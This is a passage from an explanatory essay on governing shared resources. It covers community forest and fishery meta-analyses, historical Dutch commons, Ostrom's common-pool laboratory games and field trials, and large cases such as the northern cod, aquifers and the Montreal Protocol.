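A fishery could score six without any improvement in its catches or fish stock, because those are only two of the eight outcomes. All 130 fisheries were co-managed, so the scores don't show whether they did better than fisheries run in other ways. The finding about leaders could also reflect hindsight bias, since people readily credit someone when a fishery thrives but may not mention an equally capable leader when one fails. Cinner et al. (2012) warn that co-management can worsen existing inequalities and create new incentives to overfish.

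*A global analysis of the social and environmental outcomes of community forests* (2021), by Hajjar, Oldekop and colleagues, covers 643 cases in 51 countries, drawn from 267 studies selected from more than 15,000 articles. They included only peer-reviewed studies in English on Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and each study had to compare the forest with its earlier condition or with another place. For each case, they recorded what had changed since a programme gave the community a formal role in managing the forest.

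| Outcome | Cases reporting it | Improved | No change | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the forest | 524 | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Income | 316 | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| Rights to use the forest | 249 | 34% | 12% | 54% |

The loss of rights is surprising, since a main purpose of these programmes is to give people rights. Many communities already used their forests by custom, and formal management plans often banned established uses such as hunting or logging. Some people lost access while others, often the village elite, gained income from legal sales. Benefit sharing reportedly became less equal in half of the 274 cases with information on it.

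Only 122 cases reported on all three outcomes, and all three improved in 22 of them (18 per cent). That is slightly more than the 13 per cent expected if the outcomes were unrelated (0.56 × 0.68 × 0.34, from the percentages in the table). Forest condition and income improved together in 46 per cent of the cases that reported both, against an expected 38 per cent. These comparisons are rough because each percentage comes from a different set of cases. Forests and incomes therefore tend to improve together, but gains for the forest often came at the expense of rights. Of the 186 cases that covered both rights and forest condition, 45 per cent reported that one improved while the other got worse, and in 82 per cent of those the forest improved while people lost rights. All three outcomes rarely improve together, mainly because rights seldom expand. Hajjar and colleagues also counted "no change"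 as falling short, even in three Mexican cases where the communities had held strong rights for decades.

These results mostly reflect official programmes rather than the kind of self-government that Ostrom studied, since only 32 per cent of the cases with information on earlier management had any collective management beforehand. Where people already made the local management decisions in practice, whatever their legal rights, all three outcomes were more likely to improve. That fits Ostrom's view that outside authorities do better to build on existing rules than to replace them.

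Only 8 per cent of the forest cases came from studies with the strongest designs for measuring impact. Hajjar and colleagues also excluded 54 cases with conflicting results, such as more tree cover but less biodiversity, which makes the outcomes look more consistent than they were. More than half the entries were missing from the data they used to look for causes, and they filled the gaps with computer-generated estimates. When they tested this method on artificial data with similar gaps, it usually recovered the right direction of each effect.

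A later study in *Nature Climate Change* also linked community management of tropical forests to several social and environmental benefits, as Mongabay's *Community tropical forest management linked to social environmental benefits* (2023) reports. The study's lead author cautioned that formal rights are only a starting point, because people may not receive them or be able to use them.

### How long Dutch commons lasted

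All these collections depend on which places researchers happened to study. The historian Tine De Moor and her colleagues instead set out to list all the commons in the eastern Netherlands from the region's archives. The users shared pasture, heath, woodland and peat, and their rights usually depended on owning or renting a particular farm.

*Eco-evolutionary perspectives on emergence, dispersion and dissolution of historical Dutch commons* (Forsman, De Moor and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 400 commons. The 351 with a known or estimated lifespan lasted 371 years on average, ranging from 9 to 1,110. Few ended before 1800, and most disappeared in the nineteenth century, when the state taxed uncultivated land heavily and pressed commoners to divide or sell it. The users of the Raalterwoold common objected that if the land were divided, each share would be less than half a hectare, which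 would not make up for the loss of mowing and grazing. They had already sold land to pay debts when they received an order in 1841 to sell most of the rest.

The average lifespan of the commons is weaker evidence about the quality of their rules than it seems. In the researchers' statistical model, a common founded one year later lasted 0.96 years less, as one would expect if almost all of them ended at about the same time. A common's lifespan therefore depends mostly on how long before abolition it was founded. The more useful finding is that few commons broke down in the centuries before abolition.

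Forsman and colleagues acknowledge that short-lived commons may have left no documents, but they doubt that the archives missed any large wave of failures. They did not measure the condition of the land, so a common could have survived as an organisation while its land deteriorated.

The number of commons rose from fewer than 50 in 1100 to more than 300 in 1800. In part of the region, population density increased from under 4 people per square kilometre around 800 to about 70 in the mid-eighteenth century. Forsman and colleagues think that villagers wrote rules as population growth put pressure on land that had been open to anyone. Some of the increase in commons may only reflect better record-keeping, but the sequence is very different from Brander and Taylor's model, in which more people simply means more harvesting.

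### Rules without penalties

*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) used records from 24 commons in three countries to count how many rules came with a penalty.

| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules with a penalty | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated penalties, which rise with repeated offences (ratio) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

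In 1621 the commoners of Exel, in the Netherlands, set a fine of six stuivers for every sheep above a person's limit, double that for a second offence and a heavier penalty for a third. Such graduated scales were rare, even though they are one of Ostrom's eight principles. In the Netherlands, penalties were more common for rules about peat and other resources below ground, which don't grow back.

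De Moor and colleagues suggest that English commoners needed more penalties because manorial courts made their rules, whereas Dutch and Spanish users had more say and so more reason to comply. This is plausible, but three countries are too few to establish it. The type of document may also explain some of the difference in penalties, since the English rules come from court records, which one would expect to contain them. The low share of graduated fines covers only written rules, and an official could still have let a first offender off lightly.

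The study included only commons that lasted at least 180 years. (De Moor and colleagues don't explain why the average they give for the English commons is only 154 years. It may cover only the years with surviving records.) Because the sample has no short-lived commons, the study can show that groups survived for centuries with few written penalties, but not whether penalties improved their chances of surviving.

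In *Shared patterns in long-term dynamics of commons as institutions for collective action*, Farjam, De Moor and colleagues analysed almost 3,800 instances of rule-making in 18 commons, also selecting only long-lived ones, and found that rule-making was busiest in the early years. In *Comparisons of historical Dutch commons inform about the long-term dynamics*, Forsman, De Moor and colleagues found that rules with penalties were more frequent in the first half of a common's life than in the second. They concluded that penalties may have helped to establish commons but were not the key to their survival. That doesn't quite follow, because a fine set in 1500 could remain in force for two centuries without anyone writing it down again.

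### How much bias would it take?

Published cases are not a random sample of communities, so the 57 per cent success rate among Baggio and colleagues' cases is very weak evidence of how often communities succeed. If only one community in five managed its resource well, but researchers were four times as likely to write about a success as about a failure, the literature would contain equal numbers of each.

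A preference for success stories would not by itself create the link between rules and results, because it would inflate successes with and without a given rule in the same proportion. To produce a false link, researchers would have to favour cases that fit the theory, meaning successes that have the rule and failures that lack it. Cox and colleagues' counts are enough to calculate how strong that preference would need to be.

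Among the cases with clear boundaries around the users, 31 succeeded and 8 failed, or 3.9 successes per failure. Among those without, 2 succeeded and 22 failed, or 0.09 successes per failure. The first ratio is about 43 times the second. If boundaries made no difference, the two ratios would be equal in an unbiased sample. But if successes with boundaries and failures without them were *w* times as likely as other cases to enter the data, this bias would multiply the first ratio by *w* and divide the second by *w*, making the first *w*² times the second. To produce the whole gap, *w* would have to be about 6.5.

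So boundaries could be irrelevant only if cases that fit the theory were more than six times as likely to be recorded as cases that contradict it, which is hard to believe. For monitors who answer to the users, the ratio is about 10, but only three cases contradict the theory, so recoding a few would lower the ratio considerably. For clear resource boundaries, government recognition and several levels of organisation, it is only about 2. A recording bias that large is quite possible, so the evidence for these three is weak.

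Bias can also enter when researchers code the cases. Someone who knows that a forest was ruined may read a vague passage about guards as evidence of poor monitoring. In all three reviews of published case studies, the same people read the accounts of the rules and the outcome. Hajjar's team practised until its members agreed well, but coders who all know the outcome can make the same mistake. It would be safer for one group to code the rules without knowing the outcome. However, in Cox and colleagues' review, studies that never mentioned the principles were about as supportive as those that set out to test them, which suggests that few authors were trying hard to confirm Ostrom's theory.

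The hardest problem is that the resource may shape the rules. A rich pasture close to a village is worth guarding and easy to guard, so it might have clear boundaries, active monitors and healthy grass even if the rules did little. Communities may also start monitoring because a resource is in poor condition. Cox and colleagues describe a study by Agrawal and Chhatre of 95 community-managed forests in India, where forests with a guard were in worse condition than those without. Agrawal and Chhatre attributed this to villagers hiring guards because their forests were in trouble. A simple count of such cases would make monitoring look harmful. Programmes that hand degraded forests to communities create a different bias, since a badly damaged forest has plenty of room to improve. These biases work in different directions, and counting more published cases will not remove them. Researchers would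 need to follow communities before and after a change in the rules, or assign the change at random.

### Against both extremes

These numbers are evidence against the claim that users of a shared resource normally ruin it. In the Dutch records, hundreds of commons operated for centuries, and few failed before the state abolished them. Even if, for every common with a known lifespan, another had collapsed within a generation and left no trace, about half of the combined total would still have been long-lived. A third of the community forests got worse, but most did not, and a worsening forest is not necessarily collapsing. This evidence doesn't support open access, because somebody had limited use in these places.

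The opposite claim, that communities usually succeed when left to govern themselves, also has little support. Baggio and colleagues counted 30 failures among 69 cases, and the literature may well over-represent successes. In the forest programmes, healthier forests often came with fewer rights for some of the people who used them. Only the Dutch data come close to a full count of the commons in one region. They describe farming villages that mostly had stable membership, limited outside markets and, until the nineteenth century, a government that left them alone.

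## Laboratory experiments and field trials

Published case studies can't easily show whether good rules keep a pasture healthy or whether a healthy pasture makes people more willing to guard it. In a laboratory, researchers can set up the same resource many times and change one rule at a time. Ostrom began doing this in the late 1980s with Roy Gardner and James Walker, two economists at Indiana University. They turned Gordon's theory of the fishery into a game that people played for money.

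### Eight players and a shared pool

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used the game in *Covenants with and without a Sword* to compare the effects of letting players talk and letting them fine one another. In each round, eight players get 10 or 25 tokens each and divide them between a safe option and a shared pool. A token in the safe option always pays 5 cents. The pool pays 23X − 0.25X² cents in total, where X is the number of tokens in it, and players split this money in proportion to the tokens they put in.

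Dividing the pool's total return by X, the number of tokens in it, gives a return of 23 − 0.25X cents per token. Each extra token lowers the return on every other token by a quarter of a cent, much as an extra boat in a fishery reduces the catch of the others.

The group gains from the pool only what its tokens earn there beyond the safe 5 cents:

X(23 − 0.25X) − 5X = 18X − 0.25X²

This is largest when 18 = 0.5X, so the group does best with 36 tokens in the pool and gains 324 cents a round.

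A selfish player with x tokens in the pool considers only their own gain, x(18 − 0.25X). Adding a token earns 18 − 0.25X but lowers the return on each of the player's x tokens by 0.25, so the player stops adding when 18 − 0.25X − 0.25x = 0. If all eight players reason this way, X = 8x and 18 = 2.25x, so each puts in 8 tokens and the pool holds 64. No player can do better by changing alone, since a ninth token would earn only 4.75 cents, less than the safe option pays.

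| Tokens in the pool | Payment per token (cents) | Group's gain over the safe option (cents a round) | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 | 324 | 100% |
| 64 | 7 | 128 | 39.5% |
| 72 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 | 3 | −160 | −49% |

At 72 tokens the whole surplus is gone, as it is in Gordon's open-access fishery with forty boats. Eight selfish players stop somewhat earlier because each takes into account the loss on their own tokens. With more players, their total moves closer to 72.

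### What talk and fines did

Standard game theory predicts 64 tokens whether or not the players can talk. In the last round, nobody has future cooperation to protect, so everyone overuses the pool. Knowing this, players have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. By similar reasoning, nobody would pay to fine someone else.

Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarised the results as shares of the best possible gain:

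| Rules | Tokens each | Share of the best gain | After paying for fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% | – |
| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | – |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | – |
| Fines, no talk | 25 | 39% | no better than without fines |
| One talk, then fines set by the researchers | 25 | 85% | 69% |
| One talk, group sets its own fines | 25 | 93% | 90% |
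| One talk, group declines fines | 25 | 56% | – |

When players could not talk, the groups with 10 tokens per player came close to the predicted total on average, but individual players rarely put in the predicted 8. They added tokens until the payment dropped sharply, cut back, and began adding again when it recovered. Deadman (1997) found the same swings in a simulation whose computer agents followed simple rules of thumb.

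In the experiments with repeated talk, players left their terminals before each round, sat facing one another and agreed on how much everyone should invest. They then chose in private and learned only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. When players had 10 tokens each, they broke their agreements in 19 of 368 chances. A typical complaint was that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such scolding was often enough to make the cheat keep to the agreement again.

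Groups whose players had 25 tokens each found it harder, and broke their promises 13 per cent of the time. The payoff formula suggests that this is because one cheat can do more damage when players have more tokens, so the agreement needs to be stronger. Suppose a group has agreed on 36 tokens, and a player who promised 4 decides to cheat. With 10 tokens, the cheat can put in all 10, which brings a gain of 39 cents and costs the other seven players 48 cents between them. With 25 tokens, the cheat does best by putting in 20, which brings a gain of 64 cents and costs the others 128. The researchers paid players with 25 tokens half of these amounts, to keep earnings similar.

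Fines did little to help when players could not talk to each other. A player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from someone else. Players did this often, mostly to those who had put the most into the pool. But some who had been fined retaliated against players who had put in little, whom they suspected of having fined them. The fees and fines used up all the group's gains from the extra restraint.

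Groups that chose their own fines did best. Ostrom and her colleagues brought back experienced players and let each group talk once about how many tokens to put in and whether to have fines. Four of the six groups set fines of between 10 cents and a dollar, and their members then cheated only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the two groups that turned fines down. This is the closest laboratory parallel to the villages in *Governing the Commons*, and in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom called the returns the highest in any of these experiments. But people who were already inclined to cooperate may have been readier to adopt fines, and a comparison of four groups with two can't rule that out.

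### A resource that grows back

In the token game, overuse in one round doesn't damage the pool for later rounds. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, designed a game closer to the collapse models. Five players move figures around a computer screen with 841 cells, 210 of which hold a token worth 2 cents at the start of a period. New tokens appear at a rate that depends on how many are left, and none appear once the screen is empty.

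Players who grab everything get little more than the 210 tokens. A group can collect about 665 in a four-minute period if it keeps half the cells full for most of that time and takes the rest just before the end. The fishery's stock also grew fastest at half its capacity.

Janssen and his colleagues ran the game with 33 groups. Each group played three periods without communication or fines, and three with a text chat before each period, the option to pay one token to fine another player two, or both. Some groups had these options in the first three periods and others in the last three.

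Groups that began without talk or fines emptied the screen in about 90 seconds. They did it even faster in their second and third periods, so seeing the resource disappear made them hurry instead of teaching them restraint. The researchers' statistical model gives these approximate harvests:

| Situation | Tokens in the first such period | Tokens in the third |
|---|---|---|
| No talk or fines, and none before | 290 | 270 |
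| Chat before each period | 410 | 440 |
| No chat now, but chat in earlier periods | 410 | 390 |

Many groups used the chat to agree not to harvest for a set time, so that the tokens could multiply. They largely continued to hold back after the researchers took the chat away.

Fines had almost no effect on the harvest, and the cost of using them reduced what players took home. Players who were fined slowed down if the group could talk, but didn't change their behaviour if it couldn't, perhaps because they didn't know whether they were being punished for taking too much, moving too fast or harvesting in the wrong place. Groups that had both chat and fines cooperated less once they lost them, whereas groups that had only chat continued to cooperate after losing it.

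Results from other experiments are more consistent for talk than for fines. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002) compared the two in a game where players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, and found that only talk significantly raised earnings. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that fines between players did not increase cooperation in a game with a more realistic payoff curve. Groups in the token game did better with both talk and fines than with talk alone, but Janssen and his colleagues found no significant benefit from adding fines to talk.

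The laboratory results are compatible with Ostrom's principle that penalties should start small and grow, because the laboratory fines usually lacked features of the village systems she described. In those villages, an offender knew which rule he had broken and could argue his case, and the person who caught him rarely had to fear an anonymous fine in return.

### Voting and learning from bad rules

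Talking can't help people who never meet, such as different generations. In *Cooperating with the Future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014), each member of a five-person group could take up to 20 units from a pool of 100. If the group took half or less, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing.

When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. A minority who took far more than a sustainable share caused most of the depletion. In another version, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median of the five votes, and these pools lasted. Three moderate voters can hold back two greedy ones, and people who restrain themselves only if others do can stop worrying about being exploited. Voting failed to protect the pool when it did not bind every member of the group.

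Voting works here only because most players are moderate. If three of the five were greedy, the median vote would exhaust the pool at once. The researchers also enforced the result perfectly, which nobody did for the limit on nets at Mawelle.

In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues studied how groups come to make good rules. They had 288 students play a foraging game like the one Janssen and his colleagues used. At first, some groups could neither talk nor use fines, some could do both, and some could use fines but not talk, a combination that invites abuse. Later the groups could agree on their own arrangements, and half received guidance that prompted them to discuss whether and why to use fines.

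Groups without early experience of abusive fines quickly reached voluntary agreements that worked moderately well, but the players then had little reason to find out how fines might improve them. Groups that had experienced abuse and received guidance learned to coordinate their fines and use them sparingly, and they looked after the resource better. Similar groups without guidance kept their early misconceptions and either gave up fines or used them crudely.

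This is modest evidence that people can learn from a failed rule, which Brander and Taylor thought the Easter Islanders had little chance to do. But a group of students in an experiment can ruin a resource and get another within minutes.

### What a two-hour game leaves out

These games involve small sums. In the 10-token game, each player earns 91 cents a round if the group maximizes its total earnings and 66 cents if everyone acts selfishly, a difference of about $7 over 30 rounds. Players can easily afford to be generous or to pay to punish a cheat. They might behave quite differently if a season's income depended on the outcome.

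The games also move quickly. Players see the resource on their screen run out within two minutes, while the forest in Brander and Taylor's model shrinks over centuries. Players in the token experiments also knew the payoff formula and had tables to help them use it. These experiments therefore test whether people cooperate once they understand the problem, not whether they would notice a slow decline or agree about its cause. Groundwater users near Los Angeles spent years and a good deal of money working that out.

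A short game may also make fines look worse than they are. Janssen and his colleagues note that fines produced a net benefit in contribution games with more rounds. People who expect to keep meeting have more time to recover the initial cost of establishing a rule.

Most of the players were students who started with equal resources and whose involvement ended with the experiment. Real users often differ in wealth and rank. In *Covenants before the swords*, an experiment on unequal groups, early communication helped, but there were limits to how well the groups could govern themselves. The games also fix the number of players, which leaves out the population growth that drives overshoot in the small collapse models.

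### Forest users and fishers as players

Researchers can at least run these experiments with people who use shared resources instead of students. Juan-Camilo Cárdenas invited more than 200 local forest users in Colombia to rural schoolhouses to play a version of the token game in which they decided how much to harvest. Ostrom reported in her Nobel lecture that the results, with and without talk, were broadly the same as in the university laboratories. Velez, Murphy and Stranlund (2006), in *Within and Between Group Variation of Individual Strategies in Common Pool Resources*, likewise found that talk helped members of Colombian fishing communities coordinate their harvests in a game.

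People's behaviour in such games also appears to match their behaviour outside them. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2008) ran a contribution game with fishers at an open-access lake in north-eastern Brazil. Those who contributed more also used nets with wider mesh, which let young fish escape and breed.

Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, used a game to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do, in 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia. They then compared the groups' forests. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, partly because conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol.

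This supports Ostrom's account of why people monitor each other, but it is a correlation. Members of a group with a thriving forest have seen cooperation work, and that may have made them conditional cooperators. The researchers did not randomly assign people to groups or forests, which would be hard to do.

### When outsiders make the rule

Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) used the Colombian game to test rules imposed from outside. After ten rounds without talk or rules, five groups could talk before making their choices. Five others heard that a new regulation limited everyone to the amount that was best for the group. In each round, a player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected, a realistic rate for remote areas. Anyone found over the limit paid a penalty that the other players did not see.

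This weak rule should in theory have raised the group's earnings, but the regulated players harvested more than those who could talk to one another. The researchers concluded that the regulation had "crowded out" concern for the group. Once officials had set a limit and a penalty for exceeding it, players weighed their own gain against the risk of getting caught.

In Colombia, inspections were so rare that cheating was a reasonable gamble. With one inspection every 16 rounds on average, a fine for a fixed offence has to be more than 16 times the gain from cheating to deter a purely selfish player. The regulator was too weak to deter cheating, like the careless enforcer in Ostrom's herder games.

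The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of having outsiders make the rule. The regulated groups had a weak penalty and no chance to talk, while the others could talk and faced no regulation. Researchers would also need to test groups that can discuss an imposed rule and groups that face a strict one. DeCaro and colleagues cite earlier experiments of their own that come closer to separating these effects. In those, players complied better with conservation agreements and fines when they had voted for them or written them together. The evidence is therefore fairly strong against weakly enforced rules that users had no part in making, but it gives little reason to doubt courts that back an agreement the users reached themselves, as in the West Basin.

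### Randomised trials in real communities

*Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management across Contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest field test of one of Ostrom's principles. The researchers ran coordinated trials in six countries, on forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda, groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, and surface water in China. They randomly chose 400 communities to receive help setting up regular monitoring of their resource, and compared them with 347 others.

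Most of the 400 communities started monitoring within the year. The researchers pooled the six trials and found that monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased users' satisfaction and knowledge. Because the researchers randomly chose which communities got help, the earlier state of the resource can't explain the result. The trials also suggest that outsiders can start a useful practice, although the lasting systems Ostrom studied had mostly developed their own.

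The combined figure averages over differences between places. In Peru, villagers patrolled with the help of satellite alerts, and tree loss fell in the first year, but in the second the effect was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Six trials are too few to explain why monitoring works better in some places than in others, and a year or two is a short time for a forest. The trials tested one principle on its own, so they can't show what a community would gain by adopting several together.

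Coppock, Crowley and colleagues, in *Cooperation in the Commons*, evaluated a longer and broader trial in Namibia, a four-year programme that helped communities manage shared rangeland and cattle. The programme produced large and lasting improvements in 8 of 13 indices of social and behavioural outcomes, but its effects on the rangeland, cattle productivity and household finances were nil or negative.

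The researchers suggested that the communities could not keep out herds whose owners had not joined the programme, and that the land was slow to respond. The first explanation fits the published comparisons, in which few groups without clear boundaries succeeded. If the second is right, four years may have been too short for better grazing rules to show results.

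## Large fisheries, aquifers and the atmosphere

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom studied only resources that at most 15,000 people depended on, but the best-known forecasts of collapse concern whole countries or the whole planet. The record for large resources includes a rich fishery that collapsed under government management and a worldwide pollution problem that governments largely stopped.

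### How Canada lost the northern cod

Foreign fleets nearly exhausted the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in the 1970s, and in 1977 Canada claimed exclusive control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, describe what followed. Government scientists thought in the 1980s that the stock was rebuilding, so the government set generous catch limits, licensed many more fishers and subsidised new boats. The stock collapsed, and in 1992 Canada banned fishing for it. (Dietz and colleagues date the ban to 2002, which must be a slip.)

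A government decided who could fish and how much, so the fishery was not open access. This was one of the remedies Hardin had recommended, but the government relied on bad information. Its scientists treated several distinct populations of northern cod as one stock, and a total can look healthy while boats empty one fishing ground after another. They ignored how much the number of young fish varies from year to year, so a few good years could be mistaken for a recovery. They also adjusted their estimates to match offshore catches. Offshore trawlers look for dense schools, so their catches can stay high as the stock shrinks, as happened with the sonar-equipped boats in Meadows's model. Inshore fishers were catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the estimates, but the managers paid them little attention.

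In the logistic fishery with a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes, taking a quarter of the stock each year keeps it at 500 tonnes, but managers can only set the catch at a quarter of their estimate of the stock. If the estimate is 50 per cent too high, the fleet takes 37.5 per cent of the fish each year and the stock settles at 250 tonnes. If the estimate is twice the true figure, the fleet takes half the fish each year and the stock dwindles towards zero. A proportional catch is safer than a fixed quota only if the stock estimate is roughly correct.

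The cod also recovered slowly. Under logistic growth with r = 0.5, a stock reduced to 1 per cent of its carrying capacity would return to half of that capacity in about nine years without fishing. Canada did not formally end the ban until 2024. Cod breed more slowly than this example assumes, and some fishing continued, but the delay fits the criticism that the logistic curve overestimates how quickly badly depleted stocks recover.

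Dietz and colleagues contrast two fisheries in Maine, in the north-eastern United States. The inshore fishery for cod and related species had top-down rules based on models that fishers did not believe, and many fishers broke the rules. Lobster fishers had their own formal and informal rules, which shaped state law, and nearly everyone complied. Dietz and colleagues think these rules saved the lobster fishery but probably did not cause the sharp rise in catches after 1986. The comparison somewhat unfairly favours local rules, because lobsters move much less than cod and are easier for a local group to claim.

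### How the world's fish stocks are doing

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) classed 37.6 per cent of the world's marine stocks as overfished in its latest fisheries report, published in June 2026, up from 35.5 per cent in its previous assessment. According to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), FAO now counts 2,665 stocks, compared with about 500 in earlier editions, mostly because it split up stocks that it used to count as one. Mediterranean hake, for example, went from one stock to twelve. Splitting the stocks corrects the mistake that Canada's scientists made with cod, but it makes comparisons with older figures harder. Wyke (2026), in *Five takeaways from the FAO’s SOFIA Report 2026*, attributes part of the increase in the overfished share to changes in method and newly added stocks.

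Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, studied the stocks that scientists assess in detail, which supply about half of the reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached about the size managers aim for. In regions with less developed management, fleets took about three times as large a share of the fish, and stocks were about half as abundant.

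Both findings can be true, because FAO counts every stock once, however small, and includes many that nobody manages closely. Regions differ widely. All 15 monitored stocks in the Antarctic are sustainable by FAO's standard, but only 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea are. Just over 91 per cent of tuna stocks, which international commissions manage, are sustainable. A sustainable stock may still be heavily reduced, since on the logistic curve a stock that gives the largest steady catch is at half its natural size.

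FAO also estimates that sustainable stocks supply 72.6 per cent of the assessed catch but make up only 62.4 per cent of the stocks. Wyke, writing for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, takes the gap as a sign that larger stocks tend to be better managed. That is probably part of the reason, but overfishing also reduces a stock's yield. If overfished stocks yielded 63 per cent as much as sustainable stocks on average, the whole gap would appear even if managers treated large and small stocks equally well. On the logistic curve, a stock at a fifth of its carrying capacity yields 64 per cent of the maximum.

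It's also hard to tell how much credit management deserves. Manuel Barange, who heads FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that insufficient management is a bigger problem than illegal fishing. He also said that valuable stocks such as tuna attract money for management, while managing low-value ones such as Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling". So the well-managed stocks are also more valuable, and usually fished by wealthier countries. As with village pastures, the type of resource may affect the rules people make for it.

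The world's wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s. The total has not collapsed, but stocks may still be falling, because boats can keep the catch steady by moving on to new species or, as at Bodrum, by working harder.

### Falling water tables

Aquifers, layers of rock or sediment that hold water, are harder to monitor than fish because each user sees only the level in their own well. The widest survey, *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally* (Jasechko and colleagues, 2024), draws on measurements from about 170,000 wells in 1,693 aquifer systems, in countries that account for about three-quarters of the groundwater pumped worldwide. Drops of more than half a metre a year were widespread this century, especially in dry regions with a lot of farmland. In 30 per cent of the aquifers, the decline had sped up over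 the past four decades.

Depletion is sometimes reversible. Water levels in some aquifers have started to rise again after governments changed their policies, refilled the aquifer deliberately or brought in river water. But bringing in river water moves the demand to another source and doesn't require anyone to take less water in total. The basins near Los Angeles recovered partly because of water brought in from rivers.

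As in Gordon's fishery, aquifer users have some reason to stop before the resource is gone, because a deeper well costs more to pump. That balancing loop is weak where governments subsidise electricity for farmers' pumps, as in parts of India. Some desert aquifers filled thousands of years ago and receive almost no new water, so no rate of pumping is sustainable there.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

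In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet light. Negotiations began in the early 1980s, and scientists observed a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in the mid-1980s. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting CFC production. By 2009 every country had joined.

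*Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) compares this history with what commons research would predict. The prospects for cooperation looked poor. The gases were invisible and spread everywhere, so cuts in one country would achieve little if production moved to another. Most of the negotiators would not live to see the ozone recover. Governments had very different interests. A few large producers in the United States and Europe faced most of the costs and seemed well placed to organise against a treaty.

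Epstein and colleagues list several things that changed the outcome. Scientists reached a consensus on the cause. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation, but after developing substitutes it stood to gain from a strict treaty because the company would dominate the new market. Regulators could rank all the chemicals on a single scale, ozone-depletion potential, and phase out the worst first. Poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem, got more time and a fund to help pay for substitutes. An independent secretariat collected each country's production figures.

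Several of these features match Ostrom's principles, such as monitoring and a fair division of costs. But Epstein and colleagues found no graduated sanctions and suggest that these may matter less between nations. The treaty's one strong penalty fell on countries outside it, because members could not trade the controlled chemicals with them. With only one case, nobody can tell which of these features were necessary. The prospect of regulation also gave DuPont more reason to develop substitutes, so their availability was not simply luck.

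Before the Montreal Protocol, the concentration of the main ozone-depleting gases was rising faster than that of carbon dioxide. It had levelled off by the early 2000s, while carbon dioxide has kept rising. In 2019 a *New York Times* editorial argued that the tools that had fixed the ozone hole could also fix the climate. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) agreed that the two problems share an important feature: each country pays for its own cuts while the benefits go to everyone. Climate change is much harder to address because nearly everyone burns fossil fuels and whole economies depend on them, whereas a few companies made CFCs, mostly for uses with good substitutes. DeSombre (2000) describes the treaty as "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular" in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*.

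### Why size makes agreement harder

Large shared resources are hard to manage partly because self-interested use wastes more of the possible gain as the number of users grows. In the token game that Ostrom used in the laboratory, *N* players who think only of themselves together get 4*N*/(*N* + 1)² of the best possible gain, which is 89 per cent for two players, 40 per cent for eight and 4 per cent for a hundred. Large groups therefore need rules more than small ones do, but their members can't all meet to agree on them.

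*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) describes other differences. A fisherman knows he is taking fish, but a driver damages the climate as a side effect of getting to work. Hardin's herdsman bears some of the harm he causes, whereas much of the harm from carbon dioxide falls on people on other continents or in later centuries. Big companies can avoid many of the costs by moving to another country, resource or line of business. Villagers can learn from their own mistakes and from other villages, but people managing the global climate have no other planet to learn from.

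Monitoring also gets more expensive at larger scales. Dietz and colleagues note that trees are easier to monitor than fish, and lakes easier than rivers. At the world scale, people disagree even about whom to monitor. If a factory in one country makes goods for buyers in another, the emissions could be counted against either country.

Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014), in *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, compared five large cases:

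| Resource | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | A treaty to phase out harmful gases | Production fell rapidly |
| Rhine | Agreements among the countries along the river | Several pollutants fell to half their 1960s levels by the 1990s |
| Great Barrier Reef | No-fishing zones grew from 4 to 34 per cent of the park in 2004 | More fish of the targeted species, but coral kept declining |
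| Atlantic bluefin tuna | A commission that struggled to enforce catch limits | The western stock steadied, and the eastern one declined between 1985 and 2007 |
| Indonesian forests | Central control until 1998, then more local power | Forest cover fell from nearly 85 per cent of the country in the 1960s to under 50 per cent |

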